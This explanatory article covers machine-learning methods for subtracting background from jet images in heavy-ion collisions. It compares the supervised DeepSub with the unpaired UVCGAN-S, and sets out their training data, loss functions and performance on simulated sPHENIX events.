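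A network trained to minimise the squared error in each pixel can still produce a wrong image. If a 1 GeV deposit is equally likely to come from the jet or from the background, the network's best estimate of the jet's contribution is 0.5 GeV, which is right on average even though the true value is always either 0 or 1 GeV.

### DeepSub

Qureshi and Kunnawalkam Elayavalli (2025), in *Deep Image Reconstruction for Background Subtraction in Heavy-Ion Collisions*, built DeepSub, a supervised network of this kind. It takes a 128 × 128 pixel image of a whole collision and produces an image of the same size that should contain only the jets. Training minimises the squared error between the output and the true jet image, pixel by pixel.

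The jets came from JEWEL, a program that simulates how jets interact with the plasma. Qureshi and Kunnawalkam Elayavalli kept the "recoils", the plasma particles that a jet knocks out of place, as part of the jet. DeepSub therefore trained on quenched jets from the start. The simulated events were central lead collisions at the LHC's energy, with jets of at least 100 GeV.

The background was much simpler. For each event, the program drew about 15,000 particles at random, averaging 1.2 GeV each, and added elliptic flow. That works out to about 240 GeV of background under a jet with R = 0.4, compared with 36 GeV in the example for gold collisions above. The simulation did not include a detector.

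DeepSub uses a Swin Transformer, a type of network for images. An ordinary transformer compares every part of an image with every other part and learns which comparisons are useful. For 16,384 pixels, this would take about 268 million comparisons in each layer. A Swin Transformer divides the image into windows, here 8 × 8 pixels, and compares pixels only within each window, which takes about a million comparisons. The next layer shifts the windows so that information can cross their borders. After many layers, each pixel's output can depend on a large region around it, including the background next to the jet.

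Qureshi and Kunnawalkam Elayavalli trained the network on 360,000 events and tested it on another 80,000. They compared the network with ICS, using the distance limits that the ICS developers preferred for R = 0.4. The table compares the number of jets in each range with the true number.

| Quantity | Range | DeepSub | ICS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Momentum | 200–800 GeV | Within 1% | Up to 10% too many |
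| Mass | 3–20 GeV | About 40% too many | Up to ten times too many |
| Mass | 20–60 GeV | Within 1–5% | A third to a half of the true number |
| Girth | Below 0.075 | 1–5% too many | 80–100% too many |
| Girth | Above 0.12 | Within 5–10% | Down to 10% of the true number |

These percentages describe whole distributions of jets, in which errors on individual jets can cancel, so they cannot be compared with the 3.5 GeV spread that Haake and Loizides reported, which is an error per jet. ICS made the jets look too narrow here, but it made the distributions of mass and girth too broad in the Brookhaven tests, which used a different distance limit and much weaker jets. Its errors evidently depend a lot on the settings and the type of collision.

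Qureshi and Kunnawalkam Elayavalli note that DeepSub had an advantage over ICS, a general method, because it was trained on the same kind of events it was tested on. So they also tested DeepSub, without retraining it, on jets from CoLBT-hydro, a different simulation of quenching. Except at the extremes of the distributions, the results for girth and a related measure of structure stayed within 1–5% of the truth.

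This is the best evidence here that a supervised network can handle jets from a quenching model it was not trained on. But the two models share many patterns of radiation, and Qureshi and Kunnawalkam Elayavalli say more studies may be needed before the network can be relied on for real data.

### Two claims to be first

Qureshi and Kunnawalkam Elayavalli describe DeepSub as the first machine-learning method for "full-event background subtraction", meaning that it cleans the whole image instead of correcting one jet's momentum. *Machine Learning Meets High-Energy Nuclear Physics*, an October 2026 review, repeats this claim. Go and colleagues, who posted their paper three months after DeepSub's and cite it, make the narrower but compatible claim that UVCGAN-S is the first use of "unsupervised unpaired generative models" for this task.

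Go and colleagues agree that DeepSub's images preserve the jet's structure. They object, however, that the method needs pairs of images from simulations, which are never perfectly realistic. DeepSub does need simulations, but supervised learning doesn't strictly require simulated jets. Haake and Loizides had already suggested embedding real jets from proton collisions in real heavy-ion events. This would also provide known answers, though nobody can provide them for real quenched jets.

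UVCGAN-S can have this problem too, even though it is unsupervised. Go and colleagues trained it only on ordinary jets, so it is subject to the same mismatch that Stewart and Putschke studied. Go's team did not compare it directly with a supervised network.

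## Preparing the training images

UVCGAN-S trained entirely on simulated images. The programs PYTHIA 8 and HIJING generated the jets and the background, respectively, and a third program, GEANT4, simulated how the sPHENIX detector would respond to the particles from each. Go and colleagues then added jet images to background images to make the combined ones.

### Simulating the jets

PYTHIA 8 simulates collisions between single protons. It draws the momenta of two colliding partons at random, using probabilities from theory and earlier measurements, and follows the resulting shower to the final hadrons. It does not simulate a plasma, so the jets are unquenched.

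Go and colleagues set a threshold of 30 GeV. In the July lecture, Go says this is the transverse momentum of the hard scattering, which is roughly that of each of the two outgoing partons. Jets in the simulated calorimeters mostly measure 20 to 50 GeV, because the calorimeters don't register all of a jet's energy.

Without a threshold, almost every image would show a scattering too weak to produce a visible jet. Even with the threshold, most jets start just above 30 GeV. If the number of scatterings falls as the eighth power of momentum, as in the example above, fewer than 1% of those above 30 GeV exceed 60 GeV.

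The threshold also makes the weakest jets in the collection unusual. A 15 GeV jet here either came from a parton of about 30 GeV or more that lost much of its energy outside the jet radius, or is a by-product of the scattering, such as a radiated gluon. In real collisions, most 15 GeV jets come from weaker scatterings, so test results at the lowest momenta may not apply exactly to real jets.

### Simulating the background

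HIJING simulates collisions between nuclei as many separate collisions between nucleons. To select central collisions, the team uses the impact parameter, the distance by which the centres of the two nuclei miss each other. In their earlier work on fast simulation, Torbunov and colleagues counted a collision among the most central 10% if this distance was at most 4.88 femtometres, a little over a third of the width of a gold nucleus. They also allowed pileup, where more than one collision contributes to the same image.

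The background images contain some small jets, because HIJING also generates minijets, small sprays from moderately hard scatterings. In 100,000 simulated collisions of a less central class, Torbunov and colleagues found about 100 patches of 4 × 4 towers with around 15 GeV, which they attribute to minijets and pileup. At that rate, about one background image in a thousand would contain such a patch. The rate of minijets is probably higher in central collisions, where more nucleons collide. The network learns to treat minijets as background, but they are too rare to have much influence.

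### From particles to pixels

GEANT4 follows each particle through the detector in small steps. At each step the particle can deposit energy or produce further particles, which the program then also follows. This is slow. According to Go's lecture, simulating one heavy-ion collision takes 40 minutes on a single processor. At that speed, the background images for training would take one processor about 75 years, or 10,000 processors nearly three days.

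The electromagnetic calorimeter's cells are four times finer in each direction than those of the two hadronic calorimeters, so 16 of them cover the same area as one hadronic cell. Torbunov and colleagues add the energies of these 16 cells to those of the matching inner and outer hadronic cells, which combines 18 readings into a single energy for each pixel of the 24 by 64 image described earlier.

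The sum discards which layer the energy came from, so a 5 GeV pixel looks the same whether a photon deposited the energy in the electromagnetic layer or a hadron deposited it in the hadronic ones. A jet core narrower than 0.1 also becomes a single pixel, although the electromagnetic calorimeter could resolve more detail.

### Making the combined images

To embed a jet, the team adds the energies in the jet image and the background image, tower by tower. Suppose three neighbouring towers contain 4.0, 1.2 and 0 GeV from the jet, and 0.6, 0.9 and 0.7 GeV from the background. The combined image has 4.6, 2.1 and 0.7 GeV. The network has to separate these sums into jet and background. The 2.1 GeV alone could be split in any proportion, so the network must use the pattern of the surrounding towers.

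Adding energies after the detector simulation is a good approximation because particles from the jet and the background deposit their energy almost independently. It also saves computing time, since the team can combine any jet with any background without running GEANT4 again. The approximation is weaker for the electronics. For example, if a detector discards signals below 0.03 GeV, a jet deposit and a background deposit of 0.02 GeV each are both lost when simulated separately, but together they would have registered as 0.04 GeV.

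In its own analysis of jets in gold collisions, sPHENIX (2025) avoided this problem by combining the particles from PYTHIA and HIJING before running GEANT4 on the whole event. It also placed the simulated jet at the same point along the beam as the background collision and adjusted the simulation's jet energy resolution to match recorded proton collisions. This procedure is closer to what happens in a real detector, but it makes the exact jet and background contributions to each tower harder to recover.

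### The three collections

The appendix to the paper by Go and colleagues lists the following training images:

| Collection | How the team made it | Images |
|---|---|---|
| Jets alone | PYTHIA, then GEANT4 | 635,582 |
| Background alone | HIJING, then GEANT4 | 985,791 |
| Combined | Sum of a jet image and a background image | 633,000 |

The total is about 2.25 million, but the paper's main text gives the number of training images as 1,000,000 and doesn't explain the difference. That figure may be the size of the background collection, rounded up.

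The team reserved another 200,000 combined images, with a record of the jet and background in each, for validation and testing.

During training, the program draws images from the three collections independently, so it may use a combined image with a jet and a background from two other simulated collisions. The jet and background are still useful because they are typical examples of what the combined image contains. This only works if the jets and backgrounds inside the combined images are of the same kinds, and in about the same proportions, as those in the separate collections.

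The team has published its data and trained network. The guide to its code explains the idea with three collections of photographs: cat faces, dog faces, and blurry mixtures of a cat and a dog. The network learns from many examples what cats and dogs usually look like, then splits each mixture into the most plausible cat and dog.

### Putting the energies on a logarithmic scale

Most towers contain less than 1 GeV, while a tower in the core of a jet can contain 10 GeV or more. Go and colleagues found that the network separated jets better when they first converted each tower's energy x, in GeV, to

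$$x_{\text{norm}} = \log(x + 0.1).$$

The 0.1 is necessary because many towers in the jet images are empty, and the logarithm of zero is undefined. In their work on fast simulation, Torbunov and colleagues instead raised every value below 0.001 GeV to 0.001 GeV before taking the logarithm. The table shows both conversions, using natural logarithms, for an empty tower, a tower with about the average background of a central collision, and a tower in the core of a jet.

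| Tower energy | log(x + 0.1) | Minimum of 0.001 GeV, then logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 GeV | −2.30 | −6.91 |
| 0.7 GeV | −0.22 | −0.36 |
| 10 GeV | 2.31 | 2.30 |

In GeV, the step from an average tower (0.7) to a jet core (10) is 13 times as large as the step from an empty tower to an average one. With log(x + 0.1), the two steps are 2.5 and 2.1, so the network can learn the faint pattern of the background without the few energetic towers dominating the training. With the other conversion, the step from an empty tower to an average one would be 6.6, more than twice the step from an average tower to a jet core. Adding 0.1 keeps tiny differences near zero, which matter little for a jet, from taking up so much of the scale.

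The conversion can lead to larger energy errors in the jet's core. Converting back to GeV turns a given error on the logarithmic scale into one roughly proportional to the tower's energy. An error of 0.05 is about 0.04 GeV in a tower of 0.7 GeV, but 0.5 GeV in a tower of 10 GeV. The scale also makes background harder to detect under the most energetic towers, because 0.7 GeV of background changes the value of an otherwise empty tower by 2.1, but that of a 10 GeV tower by only 0.07. Most of a jet's area, however, consists of weaker towers.

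### What "learns on its own" means

The guide to the code uses nearly the same phrase as Brookhaven National Laboratory's announcement, but in a narrower sense. In the guide, it means that the network learns to split a mixed image without training on any mixture paired with the two images combined to make it.

People still supply a kind of label, because each image comes to the network as part of one of the three collections. This label describes the whole image, not the energy in each tower. The people who wrote and tuned the simulation programs also decided what jets and background look like.

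The network builds on CycleGAN, which Zhu, Park and colleagues (2017) demonstrated in *Unpaired Image-to-Image Translation using Cycle-Consistent Adversarial Networks* by turning horses in photographs into zebras and back. Matching photographs of the same animal as a horse and as a zebra don't exist, but it is easy to collect many photographs of each species. CycleGAN therefore learns from two unmatched sets of images, which Zhu and colleagues call "supervision at the level of sets", a phrase that also describes the Brookhaven training well.

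The team's own terms have varied. In the abstract for the April 2025 poster, Go called the work the "first self-supervised application" of a generative model to this problem. The paper that followed in October calls the training "unsupervised" and "unpaired", while Rosati and Go, in another conference abstract, use only "unpaired". The terms differ in meaning:

| Term | Usual meaning | How well it fits |
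|---|---|---|
| Self-supervised | The input itself provides the target for training | Partly, because the network must be able to restore the image it has split |
| Unsupervised | No input comes with a correct answer | Well, if membership of a collection doesn't count as an answer |
| Unpaired | No record links the images in one collection to those in another | Best, because it describes how the program draws the images |

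Some researchers define "unsupervised" more strictly. In *Truly Unsupervised Image to Image Translation with Contrastive Representation Learning* (Hong, 2022), a truly unsupervised method has a single set of images, without matching pairs or information about which kind each image is. UVCGAN-S would not meet this definition. "Unpaired" also needs qualifying, because one term in the training uses sums whose parts are known, as the next section explains.

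The team also chose to train without pairs. It made every combined image from a known jet and a known background, so it could have trained a supervised network on the same data. But such pairs don't exist for real collisions, and the team wanted a method that could eventually train on recorded data.

### What the images leave out

The images contain no data from the sPHENIX tracking system. Tracks would show how many charged particles a jet contains and locate them more precisely than a tower can. The multiplicity method relies on such a count, but in tests by Stewart and Putschke, the count caused the largest bias of any input.

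The training also covers only the most central 10% of collisions. Physicists compare jets across several classes of collision because the plasma is smaller in less central ones. The background is also much weaker in those collisions, and Go's plots for the 40–50% class show totals of roughly 100 to 400 GeV, compared with about 1,000 GeV in central collisions. Torbunov and colleagues trained a separate simulation network for each class because the images differ so much. UVCGAN-S would probably need similar retraining, or at least new tests, for less central collisions.

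Finally, every combined image contains a hard scattering. In the real data, most central collisions have no scattering above 30 GeV. Go and colleagues rely on this when they propose using ordinary heavy-ion events, recorded without selecting for jets, as examples of pure background. The network never trains on a combined image whose correct jet image is almost empty, so it might turn an upward fluctuation of the background into a jet.

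## How the network learns to split an image

The combined images come without a record of their parts, so the training program can check the network's answers for them only indirectly. For example, the jets that the network extracts should look like those in the jet collection, and its output should contain enough information to rebuild the input. These checks come from CycleGAN, the network that turned horses into zebras. An ordinary CycleGAN usually failed to remove the background, so the Brookhaven team changed the design.

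### Generators and discriminators

CycleGAN consists of four networks. Two are generators. One turns images of horses into images of zebras, and the other does the reverse. The other two are discriminators, one for each animal. Each discriminator scores how likely an image is to be a real photograph rather than a generator's output.

The program trains the generators and discriminators against each other. If A and B are the two kinds of image, Zhu and colleagues write the adversarial loss for the generator that turns A into B as

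$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GAN}} = \mathbb{E}_b[\log D_B(b)] + \mathbb{E}_a[\log(1 - D_B(G_{A\to B}(a)))],$$

where a and b are real images of each kind, G is the generator, and D_B is the discriminator's score, between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the discriminator to raise this number and the generator to lower it. If real zebras score 0.9 and generated ones 0.2, the loss is −0.33. If the generator improves until the discriminator can only guess, every image scores 0.5 and the loss falls to −1.39.

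This loss makes the outputs realistic, but it doesn't tie an output to its input. A generator could return a convincing zebra that has nothing to do with the horse in the photograph. It could also return the same zebra every time, a common failure called mode collapse. Either would be useless for physics, because a realistic image of a 25 GeV jet is a wrong measurement if the collision contains a 40 GeV jet.

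### The round trip

CycleGAN therefore also has a cycle-consistency loss, which penalises any difference between an image and the result of translating it there and back:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cycle}} = \mathbb{E}_a\big[\lVert G_{B\to A}(G_{A\to B}(a)) - a\rVert_1\big] + \mathbb{E}_b\big[\lVert G_{A\to B}(G_{B\to A}(b)) - b\rVert_1\big].$$

The double bars with a subscript 1 stand for the sum of the absolute differences over all pixels. To get the same horse back, the generators have to preserve its pose and surroundings in the zebra image.

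Zhu and colleagues added a third loss, the identity loss, for turning paintings into photographs. This loss penalises a generator for changing an image that is already of the kind it should produce. Without it, the generator often turned daytime paintings into photographs of sunsets. The other losses allowed this because a sunset photograph is realistic and the second generator could change the colours back. A similar problem would arise in physics if one generator raised every energy by 5%, since the other could lower them again.

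The program minimises a weighted sum of the three losses. Zhu and colleagues tested the cycle and adversarial losses separately by training networks to label every pixel of a street photograph as road, tree, building and so on. The network labelled 10% of pixels correctly with only the cycle loss and 53% with only the adversarial loss. However, the adversarial-only network returned an identical label map for every photograph, and probably scored so well because street scenes have similar layouts. The full CycleGAN reached 58%, and a network trained on matched pairs reached 85%.

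A network can therefore get a decent average score while ignoring its input, so tests of background subtraction need to compare individual jets as well as distributions. The gap between 58% and 85% also shows how much less accurate unpaired training can be. Zhu and colleagues thought part of the gap might be impossible to close. For example, their network sometimes swapped the labels for trees and buildings, and may have needed at least a few labelled examples to learn which was which.

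### Why an ordinary CycleGAN fails here

The simplest way to use CycleGAN for background subtraction is to let A be the images of jets alone and B the combined images. The generator from B to A would then extract the jet. When Go and colleagues tried this, many of the networks learned to return their input unchanged.

An image with only two towers shows why. Suppose the combined image is [12, 5] GeV, the sum of a [4, 5] background and an [8, 0] jet. (Real towers have much less background, about 0.7 GeV on average.) If one generator extracts the jet correctly, it returns [8, 0]. The other generator then has to rebuild [12, 5] from [8, 0] alone, but the same jet could have been on a background of [3, 6] or [5, 2]. The best it can do is add a typical background, which will usually be wrong.

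| First generator | Its output | Typical result of the return trip | Cycle error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extracts the jet | [8, 0] | [12, 4] | 1 GeV |
| Copies its input | [12, 5] | [12, 5] | 0 GeV |

In a real image, the error from correct extraction would be spread over all 1,536 towers. Two generators that copy their inputs have no cycle loss or identity loss. Only the discriminators penalise copying, and this penalty is often too weak to move the training away from it.

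Some of the networks did extract jets, but apparently by encoding the background in the jet images. Go and colleagues found that these generators left faint traces in the images, with just enough information for the second generator to roughly rebuild the background.

Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler had already described this behaviour in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography* (2017). They trained a CycleGAN to turn aerial photographs into maps and back. One photograph showed a white roof with black dots. The generated map showed the roof as plain grey, but the dots reappeared in the right places when the other generator turned the map back into a photograph. When Chu and colleagues increased the map's contrast, they found a fine pattern in areas that had looked empty.

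They then added random noise to the maps. Noise of about 1% of the brightness range, too faint to see, changed the rebuilt photograph almost as much as any amount of noise could. Smooth changes in brightness had little effect. The information was therefore mostly in tiny differences between neighbouring pixels.

Such traces could distort a jet measurement. A jet with R = 0.5 covers about 79 towers, so a trace of 0.05 GeV in each would add about 4 GeV to the jet if they all had the same sign. If the signs varied, the traces would mainly distort the jet's structure.

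Hiding the background also makes training unreliable. The discriminator for jets has to be strong enough to reject images with obvious background, but too weak to detect the traces. Go and colleagues present this as the likely reason the ordinary CycleGAN worked only within a narrow range of settings, though they don't give the share of networks that failed. An experiment would have to search for that range again for every new detector or collision energy. A later observation supports their explanation, because the ordinary CycleGAN stopped working completely when they switched to stronger discriminators.

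### Two output images

Chu and colleagues suggested letting the generator write to an extra channel, a fourth layer alongside the map's red, green and blue. The generator could store the missing information there instead of hiding it in the map.

UVCGAN-S also has an extra channel, but restricts it to background. The "S" stands for "stratified", because the network divides its output into a background layer and a jet layer. A separate discriminator compares the background layer with images from the background collection. Without this check, the generator could copy the whole input into the background layer and return any realistic jet in the other.

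The team had adopted this design by March 2025, when *Application of Generative AI in Heavy Ion Collisions* (Go, Torbunov and colleagues, 2025) showed the first examples of images that the network had split and combined.

The network has two generators. The splitter S takes a combined image b and returns a background S₀(b) and a jet S₁(b). The combiner C takes a background a₀ and a jet a₁ and returns a combined image C(a₀, a₁). Three discriminators score the backgrounds, the jets and the combined images, each with its own adversarial loss.

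There are two cycle losses. The first applies when the program splits a combined image and recombines the parts:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{split–combine}} = \mathbb{E}_b\big[\lVert C(S_0(b), S_1(b)) - b\rVert_1\big].$$

In the example, the splitter can now return [4, 5] and [8, 0], and the combiner can add them to get [12, 5] again, so correct extraction no longer causes a cycle error.

The second applies in the opposite order. The program draws a background and a jet independently from their collections, combines them, and splits the result:

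$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{combine–split}} = \mathbb{E}\big[\lVert S_0(C(a_0,a_1)) - a_0\rVert_1\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[\lVert S_1(C(a_0,a_1)) - a_1\rVert_1\big].$$

Given a background image of [3, 6] and a jet image of [0, 9], the combiner should return [3, 15], and the splitter should recover the two original images.

The identity losses are less obvious, because the splitter's input is one image and its output is two. Go and colleagues add a sampled background and jet directly, without the combiner, and compare the splitter's output with the parts:

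$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{identity}}^{S} = \mathbb{E}\big[\lVert S_0(a_0+a_1) - a_0\rVert_1\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[\lVert S_1(a_0+a_1) - a_1\rVert_1\big].$$

For the combiner, they supply a combined image in place of the background, along with an empty jet image. The combiner should return the first image unchanged:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{identity}}^{C} = \mathbb{E}_b\big[\lVert C(b, 0) - b\rVert_1\big].$$

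The team included the combiner because it designed the method for more general problems than this one. According to the guide to the code, the method is meant for data in which signal and background mix in some complicated, unknown way. Real detectors are partly like this, for instance when their electronics discard weak signals. The team made its own combined images by simple addition, so a program could add the two outputs itself, or subtract the jet from the input to get the background. The disadvantage of using the combiner instead is that nothing forces the two outputs to add up exactly to the input, though Go and colleagues say that they do so "within tolerance".

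Combining two images also loses some information, because two energies per tower become one. The combine–split round trip therefore can't restore both images perfectly. But the loss is much smaller than in the ordinary CycleGAN. It mainly affects the towers that contain part of a jet, and a jet with R = 0.4 covers only about 50 of the 1,536 towers.

The combiner could still learn to mark the correct split with a faint trace in the combined image. This would make this part of the training less useful, but it would not improve the network's test results, because the test images are plain sums without such traces. The splitter's identity loss helps prevent the problem, since its inputs are also plain sums.

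### How the losses rule out wrong splits

Many pairs of images add up to [12, 5]. The table shows some of them.

| Split | Background | Jet | Losses that penalise it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | [4, 5] | [8, 0] | None in particular |
| Everything in the background | [12, 5] | [0, 0] | Adversarial, combine–split, splitter's identity |
| Everything in the jet | [0, 0] | [12, 5] | Adversarial, combine–split, splitter's identity |
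| Half in each | [6, 2.5] | [6, 2.5] | Adversarial, combine–split, splitter's identity |
| Plausible but wrong | [5, 4] | [7, 1] | Combine–split and splitter's identity, on average |

A splitter that puts everything in the background passes the split–combine check, because [12, 5] and [0, 0] add up to the input. The combiner's identity loss makes this easier by training the combiner to return [12, 5] when given these two images, so the other losses have to rule out this split.

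The discriminators do so because the outputs differ from the images in the background and jet collections. Towers with as much energy as a jet's core are very rare in the background collection, and the jet collection contains few, if any, empty images.

The combine–split loss penalises the error directly. If the program draws a background of [3, 6] and a jet of [0, 9], this splitter returns [3, 15] and [0, 0], so each image is wrong by 9 GeV. Go and colleagues multiply background errors by 10 and jet errors by 100, so the penalty is 90 + 900 = 990, ignoring the logarithmic scale. The splitter's identity loss also penalises this mistake.

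The extra weight on jet errors makes sense because most of a jet image is empty. An empty output would be right for the vast majority of towers, so its average error per tower would be small even though it missed the jet.

In the last row of the table, a background of [5, 4] with a jet of [7, 1] is just as realistic as the correct split, so the discriminators can't rule it out. The combine–split and identity losses don't apply to this image either, because the program isn't given its parts. They can only train the splitter to make good estimates for images of this kind.

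The best estimate depends on the loss. DeepSub, the supervised network described earlier, minimises squared errors and so tends to return the average of the possible answers. UVCGAN-S minimises absolute errors, for which the best answer is the median. If a tower contains 1 GeV from the jet in 30% of similar images and nothing in the other 70%, the average is 0.3 GeV and the median is 0.

If trained only on absolute errors, the network would always leave out this energy, so its jets would have too little momentum on average. The adversarial loss counteracts this, because jets without any faint deposits would look different from those in the collection. But this loss may also make the network add faint deposits in the wrong places. How well these effects balance has to be tested.

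### The architecture

Go and colleagues built the network on UVCGANv2, which Torbunov, Huang and colleagues developed at Brookhaven for photographs and tested on tasks such as removing glasses from faces and turning cats into dogs (*UVCGAN v2*, 2023). Torbunov, Huang and colleagues had designed its predecessor, UVCGAN, for scientific use (*UVCGAN*, 2022). Newer methods often relaxed the round-trip requirement to produce more varied images, but UVCGAN kept it because scientific simulations need each output to correspond to one particular input.

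Each generator is a U-Net, a network that shrinks an image in stages and then enlarges it again. Shrinking the image helps the network recognise patterns over large areas. Shortcuts between the network's two halves preserve fine detail, such as which tower contains a jet's core.

A transformer at the narrowest point of the U-Net compares every position with every other. It doesn't need DeepSub's small windows because the sPHENIX images have less than a tenth as many pixels as DeepSub's, and the U-Net has already shrunk them. The transformer in UVCGAN-S has 12 blocks, each making six sets of comparisons in parallel.

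The transformer also produces a "style token", a list of numbers that summarises the whole image. The network uses it to strengthen or weaken the filters in the second half of the U-Net. In photographs, the token might describe the colours or lighting. Go and colleagues don't report what it contains for collisions, but it could describe the overall level of background, which would let the network adjust to each event.

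One of the team's two main changes to UVCGANv2, besides splitting the output, was to use deeper discriminators, with four levels and three blocks of layers in each. Go and colleagues found that this made the network much better at separating jets from background. The deeper discriminators worked with the stratified design but not with the ordinary CycleGAN. Li says this is because the stratified network doesn't have to hide information.

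Second, the team changed the formula for the adversarial loss to the hinge loss. For a discriminator D, this is

$$\mathcal{L}_D = \mathbb{E}[\max(0,\, 1 - D(\text{real}))] + \mathbb{E}[\max(0,\, 1 + D(\text{generated}))],$$

while the generator tries to raise the score of its own images. Scores can now be any number. A real image with a score of 1.5 adds nothing to the loss, while one with 0.2 adds 0.8, so the discriminator learns only from images that it hasn't yet clearly recognised. UVCGANv2 used squared differences from a target score, which would penalise a real image for scoring 1.5 instead of 1. Go and colleagues say that the hinge loss improved performance further, but they give no figures for either change.

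The appendix to their paper lists these settings:

| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Two generators | About 32 million adjustable numbers each |
| Three discriminators | About 20 million each |
| Total | About 124 million |
| Weight of the split–combine loss | 10 |
| Weight of the combine–split loss | 10 for the background, 100 for the jet |
| Weight of each identity loss | Half the corresponding cycle weight |
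| Images per training step | 4 |
| Length of training | 400 epochs, about 120 hours on NVIDIA A6000 GPUs |

The total loss also halves some terms. For example, the adversarial losses for backgrounds and jets each get half weight, so together they count as much as the loss for combined images.

An epoch usually means one pass through the training data, but here it is probably a smaller, fixed number of steps. The program completed an epoch about every 18 minutes. To go through all 633,000 combined images in that time, four at a time, it would have needed almost 150 steps per second, which is implausibly fast for networks of this size.

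The combiner and the discriminators are needed only for training. After that, a physicist can use the splitter alone, which has about 32 million of the full network's 124 million adjustable numbers.

The team's earlier work on simulation gives some reason for caution about this type of network. In the July lecture, Go compared a GAN, which has a generator and a discriminator, with a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes it in many small steps. Both generated complete background images. The GAN took 0.42 milliseconds per image and the diffusion model 1.34 seconds, but the GAN failed to reproduce the fluctuations in the background, while the diffusion model was accurate to within a few per cent. The splitter has an easier task in this respect, because it doesn't have to generate the fluctuations, which are already in its input.

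### Does the training use paired data?

To compute the splitter's identity loss, the program adds a known background and a known jet, gives the sum to the splitter, and compares the output with the correct answer. This is almost the same as training on a mixture paired with its parts, though the guide's claim that the network never does so is true of the collection of combined images.

Supervised learning works the same way, and DeepSub's training differs mainly in using squared instead of absolute errors. The sums are also realistic, because the team made its combined images the same way. With simulated data, this loss alone could train a splitter.

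The program draws the jet and the background independently. It doesn't need to know what is inside any recorded collision, so it could use jets from real proton collisions and backgrounds from real heavy-ion collisions. This is a fair reason to use the word "unpaired", but a supervised network could train on the same sums of jet and background, as Haake and Loizides proposed.

Go and colleagues also report that the specific form of the identity losses has "minimal impact on final performance". This suggests that the network doesn't depend on the exact formula, but it doesn't show that the network could work without known answers. They don't describe the other forms they tried or report a test without the identity losses.

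Even that test would not settle the question, because the combine–split loss also compares the splitter's output with a known jet and background. The only difference is that the combiner adds them instead of the program. Once the combiner has learned to add, the two losses are nearly the same, and the combine–split loss has twice the weight. Removing that loss too might make training fail for other reasons. When Zhu and colleagues kept the cycle loss in only one direction, training often became unstable.

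Unlike a supervised network, UVCGAN-S can also learn from combined images whose separate parts are unknown, using the split–combine loss and the discriminators. This probably adds little in the simulation, because the combined images contain the same kinds of jets and backgrounds as the separate collections. It could matter more with real data, where the combined images would include quenched jets, which can't be obtained from proton collisions. However, the jet discriminator would still compare the extracted jets with unquenched ones.

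A direct test would be to train the same splitter with only its identity loss, making it a supervised network, and compare it with the full UVCGAN-S. If both did equally well, the discriminators and the combiner would be unnecessary for simulated data. Go and colleagues say that a direct comparison with existing supervised networks isn't feasible because those networks also correct for the detector's effects. This test would avoid that problem because both versions would use the same images and return the same kind of output.

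Other researchers could run the test, because the team has released its code and the script that trained the sPHENIX network. The code is under the BSD-2 licence, which allows anyone to use and change it. The full training takes about five days on the team's hardware. The guide's smaller example, with cats and dogs, would be a quicker place to start, since it trains in about five hours on a single consumer graphics card.

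## How well the method performs on simulated collisions

The splitter can return a realistic jet that is the wrong one, so Go and colleagues compared its jets individually with the true jets in the 200,000 combined images they had kept out of training. On wide jets, the splitter's momentum errors were as little as half those of the area method and ICS, and it produced far fewer false jets. All three methods did well on narrow jets.

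### How the team scored the methods

The scoring of each test image works as follows:

1. Run the jet-finding algorithm on the original jet image, without any background. The paper labels the resulting jets "real".
2. Give the combined image to the network, and run the same algorithm on the jet image it returns. The paper labels these jets "sub", for subtracted.
3. Match each real jet to a subtracted jet close to it, and compare the two.

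The team scored the jets from ICS and the area method in the same way.

The "real" jets are simulated jets as the calorimeters would record them in a proton collision. The calorimeters typically measure 20–30% less momentum than the jet's particles carry, so a jet whose particles total 30 GeV counts as 21–24 GeV, which is the value the network should return. The test therefore measures only how well a method removes background, and physicists would still have to correct for the momentum the calorimeters miss.

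The team included jets from 14 to 50 GeV, both the strongest jet in each event and any weaker ones. A 14 GeV jet in the calorimeters corresponds to particles with about 17.5–20 GeV. The jets also had to have |η| < 0.6, so that even a jet with R = 0.5 fits inside the image, which ends at |η| = 1.1.

The table compares the network with the two older methods, using the revised version of the paper.

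| Measure | R = 0.2 | R = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Spread of position errors | Slightly smaller | Up to 40% smaller |
| Spread of momentum errors | Equal or slightly smaller | Up to about 50% smaller |
| Real jets found, near 14 GeV | About 99.5% with all methods | About 92%, up from under 74% |
| Share of jets that are fake, near 14 GeV | About 0.6%, down from 2% | About 6%, down from 84% |

### Position

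A jet's axis is roughly the average position of its energy, so uneven background shifts it to one side. Suppose a 30 GeV jet has 3 GeV more background than average, all on one side and 0.4 from the centre. Once a method has removed the average background, 33 GeV remain, and the axis is off by 3 × 0.4 / 33, or about 0.036, which is about a third of a tower's width. In a jet with R = 0.2, the excess is usually smaller and closer to the centre, so it shifts the axis less.

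The team measured the error as the η of the subtracted jet minus the η of the real one. The average error was close to zero for every method, as one would expect if the background shifts jets equally often in each direction. The network's errors varied less than those of the other methods. The results for φ were similar.

The first version of the paper described the three methods' position errors at R = 0.2 as comparable, while the revised version describes a modest improvement.

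### Momentum

The team divided each jet's momentum after subtraction by its real momentum. A perfect method would give a ratio of 1 for every jet. If the average ratio is 1.05, the method leaves 5% too much momentum on average, which physicists can correct with a single factor. The spread of the ratios, called the resolution, is harder to correct because the error differs from jet to jet.

According to Li, the network's average ratio stayed close to 1 at all momenta. According to the paper, the momentum resolution for R = 0.5 improved by "up to 100%". Li explains in the slides that this means the spread fell by a factor of about two. The 40% improvement in position is a reduction in the spread, so the comparable figure for momentum is about 50%.

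In the earlier example of the area method, a background fluctuation of 7 GeV meant that a 30 GeV jet could be measured at 23 to 37 GeV. Halving the spread would narrow this range to 26.5 to 33.5 GeV.

Halving the spread helps even more when physicists count jets, because fewer weak jets then pass for strong ones. If the number of jets falls with momentum p as $e^{-p/\lambda}$, bell-shaped errors with standard deviation σ multiply the count at each measured momentum by

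$$e^{\sigma^2/2\lambda^2}.$$

A spectrum that falls as the eighth power of momentum has a λ of about 3.75 GeV near 30 GeV. The count would be 5.7 times too high with σ = 7 GeV and about 1.5 times too high with σ = 3.5 GeV, and unfolding can correct the smaller excess much more reliably.

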